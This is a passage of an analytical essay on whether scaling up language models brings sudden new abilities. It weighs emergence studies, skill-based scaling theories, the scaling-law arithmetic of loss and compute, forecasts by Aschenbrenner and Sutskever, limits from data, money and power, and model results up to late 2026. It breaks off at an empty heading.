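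Berti and colleagues doubt some of this. They say that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to judge arithmetic. For 4237 + 5487, the answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is 7,000 too low. They also object that one of the graphs looks smooth because its vertical axis goes up in factors of ten, which makes a rise from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 look like one more even step. They list four tasks on which scores jumped even though the marking gave partial credit. One of these, a translation task, is weak evidence because it was marked with BLEU, a measure that Schaeffer and colleagues show can itself produce jumps.

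### When only the whole answer is useful

A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account or nowhere, so a model that gets nine of ten digits right is no more useful to the sender than one that gets five right. All-or-nothing marking is the right way to measure usefulness in such cases, even if it is a poor way to study how models learn. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the best measure arguably depends on what people want and that they know of no research on whether people's own judgements have all-or-nothing thresholds.

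Their objection therefore counts against sudden jumps in what the model learns. It doesn't rule out that smooth improvement can produce a change of function, as it did when aeroplanes became able to cross the Atlantic. Such changes are also easier to foresee if the improvement is smooth. A forecaster who knows the accuracy per digit and its trend can estimate when ten-digit answers will become reliable.

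The same arithmetic can produce a series of jumps. A model with an accuracy of 0.95 per digit gets 60 per cent of ten-digit answers right but only 0.6 per cent of hundred-digit answers. If its accuracy rises to 0.995, it will get about 60 per cent of the hundred-digit answers right. Each tenfold cut in the error rate would repeat the jump for answers ten times as long. But the model would still be doing the same task with longer sums. It would gain a new function only if it could do a job that people can't break into short answers and check one by one.

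### Jumps under other measures

Several later studies looked for jumps with measures that change smoothly. A survey by Berti and colleagues describes one by Du and colleagues, who trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the models stayed near chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The jump remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability the models gave to the right option. The threshold was about the same for all three sizes, so it depended on how well a model predicted text, not on its size. But loss is not a perfect guide to ability, since in another experiment in the survey, two models with the same loss differed greatly in what they could do.

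Gu and colleagues found a threshold in the loss itself. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts a model remembered. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the mix, the model remembered almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. They also found a similar threshold in model size.

Even small language models can change suddenly. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model of only 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one letter at a time. Partway through training, it switched abruptly from producing fragments to producing mostly real words, and the switch was not visible in its loss curve. Because this happened during the training of one small model, it is weak evidence about what happens when models grow.

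*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and leaves open which jumps reflect a real change inside the model. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose argument Berti and colleagues adopt, think no graph of test scores can settle this. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers found a new and simpler mechanism inside the network that explains it. Nobody has looked for such a mechanism for most of the 137 abilities that Wei has catalogued.

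### Training the same model hundreds of times

Companies usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suspected that luck might explain some of the jumps. A model starts training with random parameters and sees its data in a random order, so two runs with the same design can turn out differently.

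Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times at each size. At many sizes, some models learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others did not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size.

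Suppose a model's chance of gaining an ability is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five successive sizes, and a company trains one model of each size. In 57 per cent of such series, the ability will appear at some point and stay, which looks like a clean threshold, but the size at which it appears will vary between series. In most of the remaining series, the ability will appear and then vanish in a larger model.

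Zhao and colleagues did find a true minimum size. No single-layer model succeeded, however wide, and successes began abruptly at three layers. Models had to be well above that size before most runs succeeded, so someone who trained only one model of each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

The two clusters remained when a measure based on loss replaced exact answers. This answers part of the scoring objection, since each model really had either learned the method or not. It also undermines the idea that an ability appears at a fixed model size.

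Repeating the full training of a large language model is too expensive, so for a more realistic test researchers took two trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset part of each to random values and trained it again, 80 times for each mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 per cent they split into two clusters, and above 20 per cent all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. The larger models all reached that level with the 10 per cent mixture. But the clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to reply with one of the permitted options at all, which is far from a new kind of reasoning.

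If luck matters this much, averages over many models should look smooth. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang examined 1,186 publicly available models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump on any test. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones, and some scores declined. But the models came from many developers who used different designs and data, so the average would be smooth even if every model family had made a sudden jump, as long as the jumps came at different sizes.

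### A queue of skills

Steady overall improvement could hide many small jumps, and one theory uses this idea to predict how long the gains will last. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text requires a very long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks. In their theory, a model learns the most frequently useful ones first, and larger models get further down the list.

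To see how this produces a scaling law, suppose that each piece of text calls for one skill, and number the skills from the most to the least often useful. The theory assumes that the share of text calling for skill *k* follows a power law:

*p*ₖ ∝ 1 / *k*^(1 + *α*)

Suppose also that the model has a low loss on text whose skill it has learned and a high loss on the rest. After it has learned the first *n* skills, its average loss is

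low + (high − low) × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + *p*ₙ₊₃ + …)

The last bracket is the share of text that calls for a missing skill. When *n* is large, an integral approximates this sum, and

∫ₙ^∞ *k*^(−1 − *α*) d*k* = *n*^(−*α*) / *α*

so the share shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^*α*. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the size of the model. The loss then falls along a smooth power law, although the model gained every skill in a single step.

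Michaud and colleagues measured *α* as about 0.083 in the Pythia family of language models. With this value, a model a hundred times as large learns a hundred times as many skills, and the gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks to 68 per cent of its former size. The next hundredfold increase reduces the loss 68 per cent as much as the last. It adds a hundred times as many skills, but because they are a hundred times further down the list, each is useful only about 1/147 as often.

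The theory therefore predicts a series of new skills with no obvious end, each of which helps less in predicting text than the ones before. Few passages on the web require finding a new proof, so that skill might come very late, yet people would value it far more than better spelling. Most of the late skills could equally be recall of obscure facts that hardly anyone needs. The theory doesn't predict which, so we can't use it to judge whether later skills will change what people use the models for. It does suggest that developers could bring a skill forward without enlarging the model, by adding more training text that requires it.

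Michaud and colleagues gave small networks 500 artificial puzzles, some much more common than others. The task in each puzzle was to determine whether a string had an odd or even number of ones in three positions specific to that puzzle. As the networks grew, they learned one puzzle after another, each rather suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but Michaud and colleagues had designed the data to fit the theory.

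The evidence from real text is weaker. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tracked how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted individual tokens. Some predictions improved suddenly at one size, but most improved at several sizes. The paper interprets this to mean that most predictions draw on several skills. The result could equally mean that learning is gradual at every level, and the paper calls its assumption of separate skills probably its riskiest.

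Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which of the smallest model's parameters would have to change to predict them better. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered list. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This is too imprecise to help a forecaster, because exponents between 1.04 and 1.44 would mean that each hundredfold increase brings anywhere from 83 to 13 per cent of the improvement of the one before.

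*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with published scaling laws. The theory predicts the effect of model size well, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues. One reason may be that skills depend on one another, whereas the theory treats them as independent.

A smooth loss curve fits very different theories. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes growing models as approaching an ideal model of infinite size, with the scaling law as the speed of approach. The loss gets ever closer to a floor in this theory, as it does if models are learning a list of skills. But models learning a list of skills would still have new ones to learn near the floor, while models approaching a limit might only become closer approximations to the ideal model.

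### Combining more skills at once

Even a model that learned no new skills could do new things by combining old ones. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to calculate how quickly this ability grows. They start from a scaling law for Chinchilla, one of the DeepMind models:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. No model can remove the 1.61, because even a perfect reader can't be sure how a sentence will continue. The rest is *excess loss*, which comes from the model's misunderstandings. An example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person knows at once who feared violence. A model that hesitates equally between the two groups has an excess loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on that question.

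When *N* and *D* both grow tenfold, the excess loss roughly halves. If a model misunderstood 10 per cent of passages, each calling for a random handful of skills, it would misunderstand about 5 per cent after the scale-up. If the passages are then joined in pairs, at most about 10 per cent of the pairs contain a misunderstanding, which was the rate for single passages before. One can regard each pair of passages as calling for a handful of random *pairs* of skills, so the larger model should be at least as good with pairs of skills as the smaller one was with single skills. Another tenfold step would take it to sets of four, and another to sets of eight.

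Each of these steps takes a hundred times as much training compute, because the text grows along with the model. A hundredfold increase in compute would thus double the number of skills a model can combine. A list of 1,000 skills contains about 500,000 pairs, 41 billion sets of four and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ sets of eight. So each step adds far more combinations than the last, even though it improves the loss less. Hardly any of these combinations would be useful, however, and the theory provides no way to identify the ones that would.

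Arora and Goyal expect combinations of skills to become reliable gradually. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) gives a different answer by assuming that advanced skills build on basic ones. Under this assumption, a model can do a complex task only when a path links all the skills it needs, and the links can join up suddenly, much as in a random graph.

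In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, designed a test of combining skills. They chose 101 skills that have an entry or listing in Wikipedia, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 unusual topics, such as sewing and duelling. The model had to write a few sentences on a random topic, using several random skills. When the researchers tried it themselves with four skills, they needed more than seven minutes per question. The table shows how often each model got full marks from GPT-4 in the best of three attempts.

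| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

Meta's three LLaMA-2 models provide the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same text. If a tenfold increase doubles the number of skills, the largest model should do about as well with four skills as the smallest does with two. The largest never got full marks with four skills, while the smallest got them 5 per cent of the time with two. When the largest LLaMA-2 model did the marking, the figures were 40 and 53 per cent. These are closer to the prediction, but that model marked leniently and favoured its own family. Neither comparison is a strict test, because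 the number of parameters grew tenfold but the amount of text did not.

GPT-4's results are better evidence that models can combine skills in new ways. Yu and colleagues estimated how often each combination would occur in a large collection of web text, and concluded that at least a third of GPT-4's successes with five skills involved combinations absent from its training data. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company can say how much of its lead came from scale. Training methods clearly also mattered, because Xwin, a retrained version of LLaMA-2 with the same 70 billion parameters, got full marks on 22 per cent of the three-skill questions, compared with 2 per cent for Meta's version.

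More recent experiments suggest that learning two skills separately may not be enough for a model to use both in a single answer. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested pairs of newly taught skills, such as operations on digits, in models including some with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Models were right less than 8 per cent of the time on average when they had to apply both skills in a single answer, but at least 88 per cent of the time when they applied one skill and then used the result as the input for the other. For these tasks, splitting the job into two steps achieved what the theory expects from a much larger model.

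## Why expect another hundredfold increase to repeat the first?

Theories about skills suggest how a model could keep gaining abilities as it grows, but they can't predict when it will gain the next important one. People who expect another jump like GPT-3's therefore rely on other arguments, mainly the history of machine learning and the rapid growth of computing.

### Four earlier surprises

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt argued that AI systems would continue to change in kind as they grew, because something similar had already happened four times:

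| Date | What grew | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| About 1995 | Data storage | Programs that learn from examples became practical |
| About 2015 | Computing and data | Neural networks with many layers overtook simpler methods |
| 2020 | Language models | GPT-3 could pick up tasks from its prompt |
| 2021 | Length of training | Small networks began to solve new problems long after mastering their training examples |

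Storage illustrates his reasoning. A researcher had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. The model learned from 2.87 million sentences, and storing that much text had been very expensive until then. Adjusted for inflation, a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990.

All four cases show that more of something can have surprising effects, but only GPT-3 shows that enlarging a language model can change its function. The other three cases involve different changes. Cheaper storage let researchers adopt a different approach, as Steinhardt acknowledges, and many-layered networks also replaced older methods. In the 2021 experiments, the networks stayed the same size and trained for longer on artificial mathematical data. After 1,000 steps they got every training example right but nearly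 every new one wrong, and they mastered new examples only after 100,000 to a million steps.

Steinhardt calls extrapolating from only four cases "pretty sketchy" and acknowledges that he probably favoured recent ones. Following Anderson, he looks to other sciences for support. For example, a few ants wander around and starve, while a large number form a colony that sustains itself. He thinks biology is the closest comparison, because evolution and the training of a neural network both build complicated things from simple parts. Since such changes are everywhere in biology, he concludes that we should expect them in AI by default.

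This is a reasonable argument for expecting some surprises, but a weaker one for expecting a series of them, because most of his examples change only once, and he chose them because they changed. Transistors are one of the few examples that change repeatedly. A few make a radio, 170 make a circuit that does arithmetic, and thousands make a microprocessor, but engineers have to connect them in a new way each time.

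### Counting orders of magnitude

In "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that by the end of 2027 language models will make another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He compares the earlier jump to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and thinks the next could produce AI that does the work of an AI researcher.

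His unit is *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with a tenth of the computation, adopting it counts as a tenfold increase. He treats "unhobbling" separately, his term for tools and extra training that let people use abilities a model already has. The table gives his estimates as multiples.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | After GPT-4, to the end of 2027 |
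|---|---|---|
| Computing | 3,000 to 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Better algorithms | 10 to 100 | 10 to 1,000 (best guess 100) |
| Effective compute | 30,000 to 1 million | 1,000 to 1 million (best guess 100,000) |
| Unhobbling | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent that works on its own |

On these figures, the second jump would depend less on computing than the first, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference. Algorithms also contributed to the first jump. GPT-4 cost users about as much per token as GPT-3 had at its release, though it was far more capable. Aschenbrenner infers from this, using what he calls a naive calculation, that better algorithms supplied perhaps half of the orders of magnitude between the two.

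Some algorithms help mainly in large models, as Davidson pointed out, but multiplying the two factors assumes that an algorithm saves the same share of computation at every size. For example, DeepMind's work on Chinchilla showed developers how to better balance model size against the amount of training text. Aschenbrenner estimates that this made training about three times as efficient for a model like GPT-3, and more for larger ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates the saving from the old and new scaling laws and, above about 10²³ operations, approximates it as a power law in compute. Such a gain requires both the new method and the larger model, so assigning all of it to algorithms understates the effect of scale.

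His examples of unhobbling, on the other hand, show how much can change without any growth in pretraining. On a set of tasks for AI agents from METR, GPT-4 succeeded 5 per cent of the time with pretraining alone, 20 per cent with the further training it had at release, and nearly 40 per cent with later training and tools. OpenAI also found that people rated a small model trained on human feedback as highly as a model over a hundred times larger without such training.

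Situational Awareness also emphasises how badly experts have underestimated AI. In 2021 the best models solved about 5 per cent of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Its creators thought that merely enlarging models would be an impractical way to solve it. By mid-2022 Google's Minerva had raised the best score to 50 per cent, but it did so by attempting each problem 64 times and giving its most common answer. Experts had been far too pessimistic about how soon this would happen, but Minerva's success does not show that size alone would have been enough.

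Critics have objected most to the comparison with schoolchildren. A preschooler can learn new things and plan how to learn them, and GPT-2 could do neither. If GPT-2 was never much like a preschooler, an equally large step beyond GPT-4 need not produce anything like a researcher. Critics also say that the idea of unhobbling makes the comparison hard to disprove, because Aschenbrenner can blame hobbling whenever GPT-4 fails a high-school task.

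Some critics also complain that his "orders of magnitude" measure nothing in particular. This complaint is less fair, because researchers can count operations and measure an algorithm by how many it saves. Only unhobbling is hard to measure, as he admits.

The forecast holds only if equal multiplications of effective compute bring roughly equal changes in what models can do. Aschenbrenner shows that loss and many test scores improve steadily, but he relies on a comparison of models to schoolchildren to turn those trends into a prediction about work. Models do now work as agents, as he expected, but we can't tell from that how much each factor in the table contributed.

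### An argument in four steps

In the 2021 essay on larger models, nostalgebraist set out the enthusiasts' case as four claims:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computing and data, without any new ideas except perhaps in hardware.
2. It could go on falling until a model has learned every pattern in human text.
3. A model that had learned all those patterns would have a large share of all human abilities.
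4. As loss falls, models become smarter fast enough for feasible scale-ups to matter.

The third claim may seem odd for a program that predicts text. Nostalgebraist illustrates it with a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics. A model that can't write such a book will also predict the book's sentences less well than it could, so the model's loss can still fall.

Nostalgebraist accepts the first three claims, but they could all be true even if a noticeable gain in intelligence took a hundred orders of magnitude more computing. The abilities people care about might depend on the last tiny reduction in loss, which nobody could ever afford. Only the fourth claim rules this out, and the usual evidence for it in 2021 was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2.

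Nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3's size had changed its function, and wanted better tests before accepting it. Even if it had, we would have only one observation of how much ability a given fall in loss brings, and we can't tell from it whether the next fall will bring as much. GPT-4 provided another observation in 2023, but OpenAI has not published its size, and its design and training had also changed.

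### What a hundredfold increase does to loss

The first claim has the best evidence. Shortly before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a power law to the loss of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. If *C* is the number of operations in training, and developers choose the best model size for each *C*, their formula is

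loss = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / *C*)^0.05

Since 100^(−0.05) is 0.79, each hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about a fifth.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Fall from the row above | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²¹ (roughly GPT-2) | 2.23 | | 9.3 |
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 1.77 | 0.46 | 5.9 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.40 | 0.36 | 4.1 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 1.12 | 0.29 | 3.1 |

The exact values depend on the text and on how a program divides it into tokens, so other models will have different losses. But according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit this simple kind of formula find an exponent of about 0.05.

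Halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in compute, or three successive hundredfold increases. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. He considers this very poor scaling, though impressively predictable. He argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given accuracy without changing how steeply compute rises with accuracy. However, some algorithms save more in larger models, as the Chinchilla example shows.

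Branwen estimated that GPT-3's loss was about 50 per cent lower than GPT-2's and wondered what another 30 per cent reduction would bring. Under the formula, with an exponent of 0.05, that reduction would take about 1,250 times as much compute, far more than a hundredfold increase.

Since no model can predict text perfectly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor to the formula,

loss = floor + *A* / *C*^*α*

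where *A* and *α* are constants fitted to past models. It also warns that the exponent differs between settings, so the law holds only locally. With a floor, returns diminish faster. The Chinchilla formula, with the floor of 1.69 that DeepMind published, gives a loss of 2.00 for a model with GPT-3's size and amount of text. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, a hundredfold increase in compute, lower it to 1.85. Another such increase lowers it to 1.77, an improvement only half as large.

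Developers can forecast loss very accurately with such formulas. OpenAI used one to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Forecasting a model's loss is not enough to forecast its abilities, because the same loss curve can produce different patterns of new abilities. Suppose that a model becomes able to do 100 new jobs as its loss falls from 2.23 to 1.12, and that each job becomes possible at a different threshold of loss. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, the first, second and third hundredfold increases in the table add 41, 33 and 26 jobs. If each threshold is the same percentage below the one before, each increase adds about 33. If most of the thresholds are just above 1.12, the first two increases add almost no jobs and the third adds nearly all of them.

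People who expect another hundredfold increase to do as much as the first must therefore assume that many useful thresholds lie within the next fall in loss. Those who expect much less must assume that models have already passed most of them, or that the remaining ones are out of reach. The scaling law doesn't favor either assumption.

### Diminishing returns

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. A logarithm grows more and more slowly as its input increases, so the sociologist MacKenzie warns in *AI's Scale* (2026) that each new model may be a little better than the last, but the improvements may be increasingly disappointing.

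Altman's formula can also support the opposite conclusion. If intelligence equals *a* × log₁₀ *C*, every hundredfold increase in *C* adds 2*a*, however large the model already is, even though each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Chess programs improved in much this way, gaining about 242 rating points with every tenfold increase in computing. The formula doesn't show whether a fixed gain on such a scale makes a model useful for something new.

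MacKenzie suggests two reasons why companies keep spending despite diminishing returns. They may expect the company with the best model to win most of the market, even if its lead is small. They also seem to hope that small improvements will suddenly produce a dramatic change in kind. That would require thresholds, and we can't tell from the logarithmic curve whether they exist.

Ord is similarly cautious and acknowledges that AI's effects in the world might scale much better than its loss. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* applies this idea to inference compute. Logarithmic returns would matter much less if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, though it leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

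### What Sutskever claims and concedes

Sutskever objects that the most important ability may not come from this kind of scaling. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that AI with a hundred times the scale would be different "for sure", but he did not believe it would transform everything. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

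Sutskever expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", but he immediately added that they would continue to improve, and he thought companies could earn stupendous revenue from them. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he clarified this on X a few days later, saying that scaling would keep bringing improvements but something important would still be missing.

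He thinks current models lack the human ability to learn reliably from little experience. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and has the better career. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours and can tell how well they are doing without a teacher grading every attempt. But a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

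Learning as well as a person is a much higher bar than a change of function, because a model could take over several new kinds of work and still need far more practice than a teenager. Sutskever's position also assumes that learning does not become reliable enough as models grow. His examples show the weakness clearly, but they don't compare models of different sizes, so they can't show how quickly scale reduces it. He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

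Sutskever supported the return to research by pointing out that important ideas have needed little computing. AlexNet used two graphics processors. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, used no more than 64 for any experiment. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more computing, and Sutskever agreed. Trying a new idea may take little computing, but showing that it should replace the old one can still take a scale-up.

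Both Sutskever and Aschenbrenner have a financial interest in being right. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion to pursue its own technical approach, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI.

### Can developers repeat the scale-up?

MacKenzie reports that the research group Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years and a millionfold increase takes nine or ten. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had halved the error once with a millionfold increase in compute. Halving it again would take another millionfold increase, and he thinks a third such increase is probably impossible.

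Developers may not have enough text for another hundredfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues thought that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models, so a hundredfold increase would need only about 3.5 times as much text. The Chinchilla results raised this to about ten times. Situational Awareness reports that Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a copy of much of the web, contains about 30 trillion tokens after simple deduplication.

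A model with a hundred times Llama 3's training compute would therefore need about 150 trillion tokens, or five passes through that collection. The next hundredfold increase would need 50 passes. Repeating text helps less each time, and Aschenbrenner cites research in which the benefit almost vanished after 16 passes.

Developers can look for other data, have models write new text, or rely more on reinforcement learning. One specialist told MacKenzie that AI might soon produce genuinely new training data, and expected this to lead to superintelligence. But training on computer-generated text can also make a model worse. Much of the Maltese on the web is bad machine translation, and the language researcher Lonneke van der Plas finds that a model trained on all the Maltese online is much worse than one trained on carefully selected text. Aschenbrenner sees a real chance that progress will stall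 for lack of data, though he expects the companies to find a way around the shortage. If they do so with a new kind of training, the next jump won't be due to quantity alone.

Money is a limit too. Morgan Stanley estimated in August 2025 that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028. Citigroup put total investment in AI at $7.8 trillion between 2025 and 2030, more than the United States is likely to spend on defence in those years. Aschenbrenner expects the largest computing clusters to cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At constant prices, a cluster a hundred times as large as a $100 billion one would cost $10 trillion, more than Citigroup's figure for the whole industry over six years. Investors could also lose confidence well before spending reached that level. They briefly did in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek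 developed a successful model with far fewer resources.

Electricity raises a similar problem. A gas-fired power station being built at Homer City, Pennsylvania, partly to supply data centres, will generate 4.4 gigawatts, slightly more than Scotland's peak winter demand. If a data centre used one gigawatt, a hundredfold expansion without more efficient chips would need the output of about 23 such stations.

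Chips are becoming more efficient, but some of the fastest gains will be hard to repeat. Companies moved from general-purpose processors to graphics processors, adapted those to language models, and made them calculate with less precise numbers. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness describes this decade's growth as largely "one-time gains", and he expects chips to be fully specialised by the end of the decade. At its best, Moore's law improved chips by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take 13 to 20 years. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2 per cent a year, a tenfold increase will take 116 years. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks that if the present scale-up doesn't lead to AI that can do an AI researcher's job within five to ten years, such AI may be a long way off.

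## How much of the progress after GPT-3 came from scale?

OpenAI published the size of all eight versions of GPT-3 and the amount of text it trained them on, but published neither figure for GPT-4 or its main successors. GPT-3 was informative because outsiders could compare models that differed in little besides size, and they can't repeat that comparison for the later models. For those they have estimates, test scores and, since November 2026, some figures for pretraining loss.

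*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the largest training runs of 2026 at very roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many as GPT-3 took. The true figure may be higher, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold yearly growth for the largest training runs, which would multiply GPT-3's compute by about 16,000 in six years. If a hundredfold increase counts as one step, developers have taken roughly one and a half to two steps since GPT-3.

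### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

| Model | What grew | By how much | What else changed | New use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Pretraining compute | Undisclosed; perhaps 30 to 100 times GPT-3's | Image input; design undisclosed | Questions about pictures; more dependable help with writing and code |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Pretraining compute | Undisclosed; perhaps 10 times GPT-4's | Undisclosed | None that stood out |
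| Reasoning models: o1, September 2024; o3, April 2025 | Reinforcement learning and inference compute | Undisclosed | The model works through a problem at length before answering | Mathematics and programming problems with many steps |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Probably model size | Undisclosed; perhaps fivefold | Undisclosed | Longer programming jobs without help |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Undisclosed | Several years of research; new software around the model | Open problems in mathematics; operating a computer |

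The estimate for GPT-4 is based on Aschenbrenner's estimate that it used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, while GPT-3 used about 100 times as much as GPT-2. The estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes that OpenAI kept to its rough rule of increasing compute a hundredfold for each whole version number, and so tenfold for half a number. Claude Mythos, from the AI company Anthropic, cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is larger but doesn't prove it.

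GPT-4.5 is the closest test of scale alone after GPT-4, because OpenAI made it larger without training it to reason at length. It predicted text well, and Mowshowitz points out that it scores about the same as the much later GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss. Yet people found no obvious new kind of work for it, while o1, released five months earlier, could solve problems that GPT-4 could not. This is weak evidence against the idea that every large increase in pretraining brings a new function, because the increase was only tenfold, or half a step.

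### Capability did jump again

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the level too easy to remain useful.

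ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported scores below 1 per cent for the leading models. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's articles that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

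Models also began to produce new mathematics in quantity. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

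Solutions to more famous problems followed. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to two optimization problems. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in the field in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and a computer has checked the main result. GeekRadar describes the work in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

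This is a change of function even by the strict test. GPT-3 got about a fifth of three-digit additions wrong, and nobody could have used it to settle a research question. A mathematician can now give a model an open problem and sometimes get back a correct proof.

Other measures show faster progress without such a clear change in kind. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double about every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

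The gains were also uneven. Willison lists results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 78.5. On a test of working out what a compiled program does, Astra scored 99.2 per cent within four attempts and Sol 68.7. But both scored 61 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

### The same model with different software

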